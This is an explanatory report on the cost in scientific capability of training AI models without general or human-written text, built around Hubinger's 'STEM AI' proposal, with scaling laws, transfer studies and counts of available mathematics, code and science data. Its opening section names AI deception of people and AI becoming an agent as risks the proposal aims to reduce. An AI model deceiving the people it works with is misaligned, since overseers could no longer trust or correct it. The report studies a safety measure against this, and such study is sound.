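# What scientific AI loses when general and human-written data are left out of its training

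## What would be excluded, and how can the cost be measured?

Today's large AI models learn mostly from ordinary human writing, such as web pages, books, news and conversation. Some safety proposals would leave that writing out and train a model only on mathematics, science, engineering or code, so that it learns little about people. How much scientific ability such a model would lose is an empirical question, and researchers ran most of the relevant experiments for other purposes.

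*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one version, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's inner workings) to check that it represents nothing outside that material. A model without detailed information about human behaviour should be much worse at deceiving people. Hubinger also suspects that a model is more likely to become an agent if it learns to model agents such as humans, so one that has no information about humans may be easier to keep safe.

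Hubinger considers two practical questions about STEM AI. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build the system this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He doesn't judge whether STEM AI is training competitive, since that depends on how hard scientific problems turn out to be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. He is more worried about performance competitiveness, which he calls "perhaps one of the biggest sticking points", because a system confined to science has far fewer uses. But he thinks STEM AI could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI through advances in protein folding or nanotechnology. He rules out using it to help align later AI systems, because that would require the model to think about people.

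Training on general text might make a model better at science. If so, a model trained without it would be weaker even in its own field, and would need more compute or more scientific data to catch up. Hubinger asks whether science is harder to learn than language and whether science alone is useful enough, but he doesn't discuss this possibility.

### How developers make a language model

The Allen Institute for AI published the data and every training stage of its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025), which makes them a convenient example. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

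A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the token that came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The loss is the model's average error at this task, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one in two gives a loss of 0.69, and one in ten gives a loss of 2.3.

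The first stage, pretraining, covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3, and work on the base model uses over 90 percent of all compute. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens follows, with much more mathematics, code and question answering. Other developers use continued pretraining, in which they give a finished general model further next-token training on a single field. Post-training comes last. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples with long reasoning traces (written intermediate steps), then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

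Human writing can enter at any of these points. A developer who removed web pages from pretraining but then post-trained on ordinary chat would undo part of the restriction.

### How much to leave out

The mildest restriction drops general data, meaning text that nobody selected for science, mathematics or code, and keeps what scientists and programmers wrote. In the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, web pages make up 76.1 percent of the tokens, academic documents 13.6 percent, code 6.9 percent and mathematical web pages 2.6 percent, with small amounts of scientific papers and encyclopedias. Without the ordinary web pages and the encyclopedias, about 24 percent would remain, or 1.4 trillion tokens counting repeats. This division is imprecise. Many ordinary web pages are about science, and Ettinger and colleagues sorted the academic documents into the same 24 topics as the web pages, including politics.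 Unless someone also filtered the papers by subject, those on psychology and economics would remain, and a model could learn a good deal about people from them.

A stricter restriction would drop all human-generated data, including papers and code. It would leave measurements, such as telescope readings and DNA sequences, along with simulations and formal proofs that a computer can check line by line. Formal proofs are a borderline case, since people wrote many of them. Almost nothing in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix would remain.

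The strictest restriction also excludes synthetic data from models trained on human text, which matters more than it once did. Ettinger and colleagues label about 57 percent of the tokens in the 100-billion-token middle stage of Olmo 3's training as synthetic, including reasoning traces from Google's Gemini models and question-and-answer cards made from Reddit posts. A model trained on such data might indirectly learn much of what people write about without training on any page a person wrote.

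Most experiments test only the mildest restriction, which is the easiest to test because it leaves enough text to train an ordinary language model. Evidence on stricter restrictions comes mainly from other kinds of systems, such as protein models and theorem provers, and applies less directly.

### The basic scaling law

To put a number on the cost, researchers lean on scaling laws: formulas, fitted to many training runs, for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The usual one is

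L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

- L is the loss on text held back from training.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- L∞ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- A and α describe the penalty for a model of limited size: A sets how large it is, and α how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for limited data.

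The compute C needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens is about 6ND arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, for a total of 6N per token.

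*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fitted the loss formula to models of up to 16 billion parameters, obtaining L∞ = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The paper's large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla.

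If a developer always splits the compute budget optimally between N and D, the two shrinking terms fall in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), here about C^(−0.15). Because this exponent is small, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 90 times the compute.

These constants are somewhat uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, puts A at 482 instead of 406, and the two sets of estimates differ by far more than chance would explain. The best-known result, that the ideal is about 20 training tokens per parameter, seems more reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports the same ratio under three ways of counting parameters. A bigger problem for restricted training is that the formula adds the size term and the data term, which implies that model size and data act independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues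 (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they interact. On their own training runs, the standard formula missed the loss of the largest ones by 5.2 percent on average, while a version with one extra exponent linking N and D missed by 0.7 percent. The standard formula did worst where size and data were most out of proportion, as they would be for a large model with too little scientific text to train on.

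### Four ways to state the cost

The simplest measure is loss at equal compute. Researchers train one model on the full mix and another on the restricted mix, using the same compute C for each, and compare their losses on the same held-out scientific text. The text has to be the same because each dataset has its own minimum achievable loss, L∞.

A loss gap is hard to interpret by itself, however, because its price depends on scale. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, a gap of 0.02 at 2 × 10^19 operations is worth about 12 percent more compute. At Chinchilla's budget the same 0.02 is worth nearly 70 percent more, although it amounts to only one percent of the loss. (An error of 5 percent in the scaling law would swamp it.)

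Researchers therefore often convert the gap into a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute one recipe needs to reach the same loss as another. *LeRoPE* (2026), which proposes a change to how models keep track of word order, uses this method to compare its design with the ordinary one. It plots loss against compute for the ordinary design, then finds how much compute that design needs to match the new one's loss. For restricted training, the multiplier is how many times more compute the restricted recipe needs to match the full one's loss.

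In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure, the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that the full-data model needed to reach the filtered model's final loss. In one experiment, they trained small models on children's stories and left some topics out of the filtered models' data. On stories about deadlines, which the filtered model had never seen, the ratio was 0.65, meaning the full-data model had reached that loss about two thirds of the way through its training. On topics that every model had seen, the filtered models' ratio was 0.96. This second ratio is the relevant kind for restricted training because it measures how leaving out some text affects skill at the rest.

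Leaving out general text can also make training more efficient. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained over 500 models and selected web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Compared with training on the selected documents, it took 4.7 times as much compute to do equally well on ten standard tests with unfiltered web text, and 2.1 times as much with an already well-filtered collection. Much general text is a poor use of compute for any given purpose. Because a poor general mix is easy to beat, a fair test of restricted training has to compare it with a good one.

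If scientific data runs out at D_max, the formula implies that no model, however large, can get its loss below L∞ + B·D_max^(−β). When the full recipe does better than that, no amount of extra compute used on a larger model closes the gap, so the multiplier has no finite value. A third measure, effective data, suits this case. It is the number of extra scientific tokens that a model trained from scratch would need to match one that had first learned from general text.

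All three measures rest on loss, but users of a scientific model care about how well it solves problems. The fourth measure, the benchmark gap, is the difference in scores on tests such as mathematics contests or science exams. Loss does not always predict these scores, so two models with equal loss may differ at solving problems. A benchmark gap can be converted back into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a way to do this for improvements made after training, which is to find a smaller model with the improvement that beats a larger one without it, and use the difference in their training compute. The two models should otherwise be as similar as possible.

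Loss, compute multipliers and effective data mostly measure training competitiveness. Benchmark gaps come closer to measuring performance competitiveness, to the extent that the benchmarks resemble the work people want done.

### Specialists and generalists differ in more than their data

It is tempting to skip all this and compare an existing scientific model with an existing general one. The trouble is that the two usually differ in size, training budget and post-training as well as in what they read, and these other differences can be enormous. Ettinger and colleagues report scores on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, for several general-purpose models of about 30 billion parameters:

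| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 28.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 32 billion | 80.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 80.8 |

All of these developers included general text in training. The 76-point gap between the two Olmo models comes from a new data mix, new post-training and reasoning at length before answering. Olmo 3 also matches Qwen 3 on this contest after training on about a sixth as many tokens. If a scientific specialist trailed a generalist by 30 points on the same contest, its restricted training data might explain all of the gap or none of it.

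A mixture ablation avoids most of this. Researchers remove one kind of data, retrain the same design from scratch and compare the results. They must still choose what to hold constant. Suppose the full mix has 100 billion tokens, 25 billion of them scientific. The restricted model could train on those 25 billion alone, but some of its weakness would then come from having a quarter of the compute. Researchers could instead add 75 billion more scientific tokens, which would test whether general text is more useful than additional scientific text. This second comparison is fairer for a developer with scientific text to spare, but the first is more realistic for one who has already used up the supply.

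## How much scientific data does general text replace?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made the first estimate of effective data in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). Their target was Python code, not science. They chose it because it overlaps a little with English, in comments and function names, but is otherwise quite different.

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" compared language models trained in three ways. Some learned Python from scratch. Others trained first on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, then on Python. The rest trained first on an equal mix of text and code in other languages, such as C and Java, then on Python. Model size and the amount of Python each varied by a factor of about 10,000, and the largest Python dataset had 22 billion characters. Every run continued until the loss on held-out Python stopped falling.

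Let D_F be the number of characters of Python that a pretrained model trains on, and D_T the effective data, meaning the extra Python that a from-scratch model of the same size would need to match it. With 300,000 characters of Python, for example, a pretrained model of 40 million parameters did as well as a from-scratch model with about 1,000 times as much. Hernandez and colleagues found that a simple formula described their results:

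D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here N is the number of parameters, and α and β are unrelated to the exponents in the previous section's loss formula. After pretraining on text alone, k = 1.9 × 10^4, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. After pretraining on the mix of text and other code, k = 2.1 × 10^5, α = 0.096 and β is again 0.38.

Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 million characters of Python. The formula gives 1.9 × 10^4 × 27.5 × 2,630, or about 1.4 billion characters. Pretraining on text was worth about 14 times the real data. The same calculation for other amounts of Python gives:

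| Python available (characters) | D_T from text | Ratio to real data | D_T from text and other code | Ratio to real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.6 billion | 600 | 2.1 billion | 2,100 |
| 100 million | 1.4 billion | 14 | 3.2 billion | 32 |
| 10 billion | 3.2 billion | 0.3 | 5.0 billion | 0.5 |

D_T grows much more slowly than the real data does. For text alone, the two are equal at about 2.5 billion characters.

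The last row is not reliable, because the formula fits only when target data are scarce. Hernandez and colleagues define scarce as at most 10 percent of D(N), the amount of Python that brings a model of size N within about 1 percent of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. For a billion-parameter model, 10 billion characters would be scarce only if D(N) were at least 100 billion, more than four times all the Python they had. They also note that D_T is much larger than D_F throughout the scarce range, but in the last row it is smaller, so that row almost certainly lies outside the range of the fit. In their training runs on 10 billion characters, pretrained and from-scratch models reached similar losses for the same compute, even without counting the compute for pretraining, which suggests that pretraining has little benefit with that much Python.

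Web text contains some Python, so some of the apparent transfer might have come from that Python. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text, roughly the amount that would explain how well their larger models predicted Python before being trained specifically on it. If the Python already in the text were the whole explanation, this addition should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the effect was transfer from text.

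Replacing half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages more than doubled D_T at 100 million characters, which is mildly encouraging for restricted training. But no model was pretrained on other programming languages alone, so it's unclear whether the remaining text was still necessary.

### Scarce data and plentiful data

With a small, fixed amount of Python data, the models trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size. The pretrained models kept improving with size, though more slowly than they would have with ample Python data.

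The formula for D_T suggests why. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier written the loss as

L ≈ [(N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C/D]^(α_D)

where N_C, D_C, α_N and α_D are fitted constants. For a from-scratch model, D is the fixed supply of Python, so the second term stays put however large the model gets. For a pretrained model with scarce target data, Hernandez and colleagues replace D with D_T. The second term becomes D_C/(k · D_F^α · N^β), which shrinks as N grows. In effect, a larger model gets more out of the same general text. Since β is about twice α, making the model 10 times larger raises D_T about as much as collecting 100 times more Python. This is only a sketch of the full loss curve, because the underlying formula fitted their from-scratch Python runs poorly.

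With more than 100 million characters of Python, models of 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when first pretrained on text. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times D(N). Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because pretraining seems to set the weights in a way that later training has trouble undoing. They had done little tuning of the learning rate and other settings for pretrained models, and they warned that large models might behave differently.

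One possible cause of ossification is repetition in the pretraining text. In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues deliberately repeated part of the text before training on Python. The effect was large only in an extreme case, when repeats made up 90 percent of the tokens and occurred at the most damaging frequency. That model was only as good at Python as a model 1.6 times smaller trained from scratch. They still suspect that subtler repetition, such as near-identical documents, explains much of ossification. The problem isn't limited to text. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) reports something similar in a network pretrained on unlabelled molecules, which started from a better position but then gained less from additional target data.

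### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues varied the amount of target data but not the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied both, using a formula from earlier work on images:

L(p, f) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

- p is the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of target data.
- E is the irreducible loss on the target data.
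- A·p^(−α) is the part of the remaining loss that more pretraining can remove.
- G is the transfer gap, which stays however long pretraining lasts. Only more target data reduces its effect.

Barnett took 15 checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The checkpoints had been pretrained on 0.5 billion to 300 billion tokens. He trained each one further on samples of 10 to 1,100 tokens from five datasets, for 750 runs in all.

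| Target data | Transfer gap G | 95% interval | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers from arXiv | 0.166 | 0.00–0.17 | 1.758 |
| Cat genome | 0.548 | 0.52–0.60 | 2.677 |
| Enron company emails | 0.595 | 0.44–0.86 | 1.373 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.95–1.98 | 1.367 |
| Encyclopedia of an invented world | 2.570 | 2.34–3.05 | 0.538 |

For the statistics textbook, the fitted pretraining term had fallen to about 0.10 by the last checkpoint, compared with a gap of 1.31. On this fit, more pretraining of the same kind could remove less than a tenth of the remaining reducible loss. Removing the rest would require more text like the textbook.

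The low gap for mathematics papers may mostly reflect transfer from old mathematics papers to new ones, so it probably doesn't show that general text transfers well to mathematics. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which includes a large set of arXiv papers. Barnett used papers that appeared later, so the model had not memorised them, but it had trained on many others like them.

The genome figure is misleading for a different reason. Taken literally, it would mean that English prepares a model for DNA better than for a statistics textbook. Barnett attributes this to the genome data having little structure for the model to learn, as the high irreducible loss suggests. He compares the data to a file of random digits. Once a model has learned that the digits are random, it can do no better, so the gap is small even though nothing useful has transferred. A genome also runs to billions of letters,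 and a model given 1,100 tokens could hardly find structure that only appears across much longer stretches. We therefore can't tell from the fit whether the genome data lacked structure or there was too little of it. The genome results were also the most erratic of the five.

### Later transfer laws

These two studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their models had at most a few billion parameters, both measured only loss, and neither included reinforcement learning, which now strongly affects how well a model solves scientific problems. Newer studies of transfer laws mostly share these limits, but they use far more target data and revise several of the earlier conclusions.

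Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, come closest to the case that matters for restricted training. They pretrained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, only about 0.3 percent of which was mathematics or code by their estimate. Then they continued training on either code or mathematical web pages. The law that fitted best was

L(D₁, D₂) = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

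where D₁ is the number of general tokens and D₂ the number of target tokens. More general pretraining lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, but it also weakens the exponent on D₂, so each additional target token helps less. In their fits for a model of 0.1 billion parameters, every tenfold increase in general tokens lowers that exponent by about 0.01 for code and 0.04 for mathematics. On this account, ossification is a gradual loss of flexibility that begins well before pretraining does any net harm. Barnett's formula has no such interaction, and its typical error was about 40 percent larger on code and nearly twice as large on mathematics.

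If the law held indefinitely, lightly pretrained models would eventually overtake heavily pretrained ones. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in related experiments that enlarged a general model and kept training it on web text, but the results were too noisy to show whether it occurs. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues fitted laws for many target domains in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) and did not find the weakening exponent. Liew and Kato suggest that this may be because that study used fewer tokens. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a more severe version of the problem, "catastrophic overtraining", and its theoretical analysis implies that the damage is worst when pretraining and fine-tuning have little in common.

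The clearest crossover so far comes from work on human languages. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained 2-billion-parameter models on a single language, either from scratch or starting from a multilingual model. The multilingual start was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. That is roughly 70 to 140 tokens per parameter, several times the compute-optimal ratio of 20. Longpre and colleagues have no clear explanation for the crossover, which came later for larger models. If similar numbers held for code, which is far from certain, the roughly 400 billion tokens of code in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix would be enough for a model of this size to do without general text.

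Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, put general and specialist tokens into a single data term:

L = E₀ + E_Δ + A/(D_k^(α₁) + c·D^(α₂)) + B·N^(−κ)

D_k is the number of specialist tokens and D the number of general ones, while c and the two exponents determine how well one substitutes for the other. E_Δ is an extra error that shrinks as the model or its specialist data grows. Seto and colleagues at Apple fitted this formula to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and predicted the loss of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012.

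In one study, researchers divided a large web collection into 16 topics and trained a specialist model on each. At 1.3 billion parameters, specialists with no general pretraining did much worse than a single model trained on everything, but pretraining on about 40 billion general tokens was enough for them to match that model. At 125 million parameters, specialists did better without general pretraining, which is consistent with what Hernandez and colleagues found in small models with plentiful data.

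The result for the larger models is weaker evidence against restricted training than it looks. The 16 specialists shared one budget of 120 to 360 billion tokens, so without a general stage each trained on only 7.5 to 22.5 billion, while the general model trained on the full budget. A developer building one scientific model would not have to divide the budget. Seto and colleagues say that with a single target domain, one should train on it for as long as the data last. Their topics also came from ordinary web text, so they were probably closer to general text than most scientific data is.

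How transfer depends on model size is less clear. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the formula of Hernandez and colleagues to models pretrained on heart recordings. The exponent on model size, β, was negative on all six tasks, meaning that pretraining saved relatively more data for smaller models. The study used no text, so it doesn't refute the Python result, but it does show that β = 0.38 is not a general constant. The exponent on target data, α, is also hard to interpret. Hernandez and colleagues took a small α to mean that two kinds of data are close, whereas the heart paper takes a small exponent (0.42, for data on structural heart disease) to mean that transfer is limited.

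*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical result for a much simpler method, ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Transfer from pretraining data to target data can make the loss fall with a better exponent than either dataset gives alone, but only when the amount of pretraining data is within a certain range relative to the target data. Exponents fitted at one ratio of general to target data may therefore not hold at another.

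The order of training also matters. Hernandez, Barnett, and Liew and Kato all put general text first and target data second. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, compares this with mixing the target data into pretraining from the start. It used models of 1 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens of pretraining and only 300 million tokens each of chemistry, written music or mathematical proofs. Both groups of models finished by training on the target data. The mixed recipe matched the best loss of the usual order with 1.4 times fewer pretraining tokens for chemistry, 1.56 times fewer for proofs and 1.75 times fewer for music. The general text kept the models from memorising the target data, even after about 33 repetitions. When target data are this scarce, estimates of D_T based on training on general text first probably understate the value of that text.

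## Are there enough mathematics, code and science data?

General text helps most when data from the target field are scarce, so how much a model loses without it depends on how much scientific data there is. Open collections of mathematics, code and academic papers hold about 6 trillion tokens, counting overlaps once. More than four fifths of this is code, and people wrote almost all of it.

### What the open collections contain

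Most open mathematics collections come from Common Crawl, a public web archive that probably holds more than 100 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) estimates that less than 1 percent of the archive is mathematical. The paper's own collection, from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 133 billion tokens. A program that grades pages for mathematical reasoning gave its top marks to 52 billion of them. MegaMath-Web has 264 billion tokens, FineMath has 34 billion, and Proof-Pile-2, a mix of web pages, papers and mathematical code, has 55 billion.

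These figures can't be added together because the collections share pages. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues took the addresses of pages already in MegaMath, FineMath and two other collections, then extracted the text again with better handling of equations. With each page counted once, the total is probably not much more than MegaMath-Web alone. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open general model, pools MegaMath with several other mathematics collections and gets about 344 billion tokens, but this seems to include MegaMath's code and synthetic text. *DataOrchestra* (2026) counts 371 billion tokens in MegaMath with those parts included, more than in the whole *K2-V2* pool. Differences in tokenizers and filtering evidently outweigh whatever the other collections add.

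A bigger collection isn't necessarily better. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues took a general model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on 9 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 300 billion, 30 percent of them from a single mathematics collection. With Nemotron-CC-Math, the model solved 44.2 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 31.6 percent with MegaMath-Web. Each run used only about 90 billion tokens of mathematics, so the comparison is about the quality of the collections.

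Code is far more plentiful. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released The Stack v3, a copy of public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub as of August 2025. Without near-duplicates and low-quality files, it has about 4.9 trillion tokens, compared with 550 billion for The Stack v2 (2024). The raw collection grew only from 67.5 to 113.7 terabytes, so most of the ninefold increase comes from keeping a larger share of it. Much of the extra code may be of little use for science. The first few repositories in the dataset's preview include a navigation-bar exercise, a calculator and two personal portfolio sites. Licensing can also shrink the supply. *Common Corpus* (2025) keeps only the permissively licensed code from the first two versions of The Stack, which comes to 283 billion tokens.

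The academic documents in the Olmo 3 mix total about 0.8 trillion tokens, although some are repeats and some are not about science. The older peS2o dataset, which the Allen Institute drew from its S2ORC database of papers, has only tens of billions of tokens, and the two probably overlap a good deal.

Formal proofs add few tokens. Mathlib, the main library of proofs in the computer-checkable language Lean, had roughly two million lines in 2025. Even at 50 tokens a line, that would be only 0.1 billion tokens. Mathlib is also on GitHub, so The Stack may already include much of it.

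| Collection | Year | Tokens (billions) | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMath-Web | 2025 | 264 | 264 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 2025 | 133 | 0 (mostly the same pages) |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 2024 | 55 | 0 (mostly overlaps) |
| FineMath | 2025 | 34 | 0 (mostly the same pages) |
| The Stack v3 | 2026 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| The Stack v2 | 2024 | 550 | 0 (older version) |
| Academic documents in Olmo 3 | 2025 | 800 | 800 |
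| Mathlib | 2025 | under 0.1 | 0 (negligible) |
| **Total** | | | **about 6,000** |

A developer who wanted only carefully selected code would have much less. The mathematics, code and papers in the Olmo 3 mix total 1.4 trillion tokens, counting repeats, of which about 0.4 trillion are code. The supply for restricted training is therefore between 1.4 and 6 trillion tokens, depending mainly on how useful ordinary software is for training a scientific model.

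### Biological sequences

Public databases also hold trillions of letters of DNA, far more than everything in the table. But a model can learn much less from a letter of DNA than from a token of text. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, per letter. Training can't lower the loss by more than that, and in practice lowers it by far less because most DNA is hard to predict. Proteins are built from 20 amino acids, so the loss for a protein model starts at ln 20, or 3.0, per amino acid. For a text model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss starts at 10.8 per token and falls to around 2.

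The token count is also somewhat arbitrary. A tokenizer that grouped DNA letters in sixes would cut the number of tokens by a factor of six without changing the data. Many sequences are also near-copies of one another. For example, the genomes of two people differ at only about one letter in a thousand. And training on genomes, however many, won't teach a model to read a physics question or write a program.

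Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *TheBioCollection*, partly work around this problem by turning database records on molecules, proteins, genomes and cells into English descriptions, with special markers around the sequences. The resulting dataset has 52.6 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the total above. They still added papers from PubMed and two preprint servers during training, to preserve the general scientific and language ability that structured data alone doesn't provide.

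### How large a model could train on this?

The rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is an answer to the question of how best to divide a fixed amount of compute. Because C = 6ND, a model that is 1 percent larger has to train on about 1 percent less data. The best split is where this trade no longer changes the loss. In the loss formula, that happens when

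α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

The exponents α and β are close, so N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of C. Their ratio depends on the fitted constants. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, the two sides of the equation for Chinchilla are 0.028 and 0.046, which would favour a smaller model and more data. The ratio of 20 comes from their two other methods, which compared training runs more directly.

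With D = 20N, the compute is C = 0.3·D². For the two estimates of the supply, treating all of it as unique, this gives:

| Unique tokens | Passes | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 1 | 70 billion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 1.4 trillion | 4 | 280 billion | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| 6 trillion | 1 | 300 billion | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 trillion | 4 | 1.2 trillion | 1.7 × 10^26 |

The top row is exactly the size of the 2022 model Chinchilla, and the bottom row is close to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Four passes over 6 trillion tokens would use about a third as much compute. Many leading models used less than Grok 4. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier,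 according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

The quantity of data alone doesn't rule out a restricted model near the frontier, as long as ordinary software is about as good for training as other text. But if only the 1.4 trillion selected tokens are useful, training on them four times would use about 2 percent of Grok 4's training compute.

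The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some parameters for each token, and these models seem to need more data per active parameter. Nesov guesses 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter for a model with an eighth of its parameters active. At 60, one pass over 6 trillion tokens would suit a model with 100 billion active parameters. Training it would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, a third of the figure in the table.

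Most developers train on far more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. The rule minimises training compute, but a model also uses about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes in use. A smaller model trained for longer takes more compute to train but less to run, so it saves compute overall if enough people use it. The largest openly released Qwen2.5 model, for example, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per parameter. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, mention ratios as high as 2,000. At 250 tokens per parameter, one pass over 6 trillion tokens would suit a model of only 24 billion parameters.

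Matching the token counts of recent general training runs would also take several passes. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, equal to three passes over the 6 trillion, and its successor, Qwen 3, was trained on 36 trillion, equal to six. Even *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model built mainly for programming, describes pretraining on 10.6 trillion tokens, including general web text.

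The gap between the data developers need and the data available is likely to widen. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, developers would need about 2.2 times as much data each year. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by only 3 percent a year. Growth in code is harder to judge because most of the recent jump came from looser selection.

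### How far repetition stretches the data

The figures for four passes assume that a repeated token is as good as a new one. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that this is nearly true. They trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. One trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion different tokens. Galactica, an earlier model, was trained for 4.25 passes over scientific text, and its loss on held-out text fell throughout.

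Muennighoff and colleagues described the value of repetition with the formula

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. The constant R* is estimated at about 15. Four passes are then as useful as 3.7U fresh tokens, 16 passes are as useful as about 10.5U, and no number of passes is more useful than 16U.

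This formula is too optimistic at the high end, because it implies that repetition never does harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text often enough begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is known as overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but expected that better training settings could prevent it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead add a penalty to the ordinary loss formula. In its simplest form it is

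P·R·N/U

where P is a fitted constant. Repetition therefore hurts more when the model is large or the dataset is small. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, a more detailed version of their law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while the law from Muennighoff and colleagues recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

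Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh data. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about

2.7·(D/N)^0.24

passes. At 20 tokens per parameter this is 5.5 passes, which would make them worth 3.25 fresh ones. The formula from 2023 gives 4.9. For a supply of 6 trillion tokens, that is the difference between about 20 trillion and 29 trillion effective tokens.

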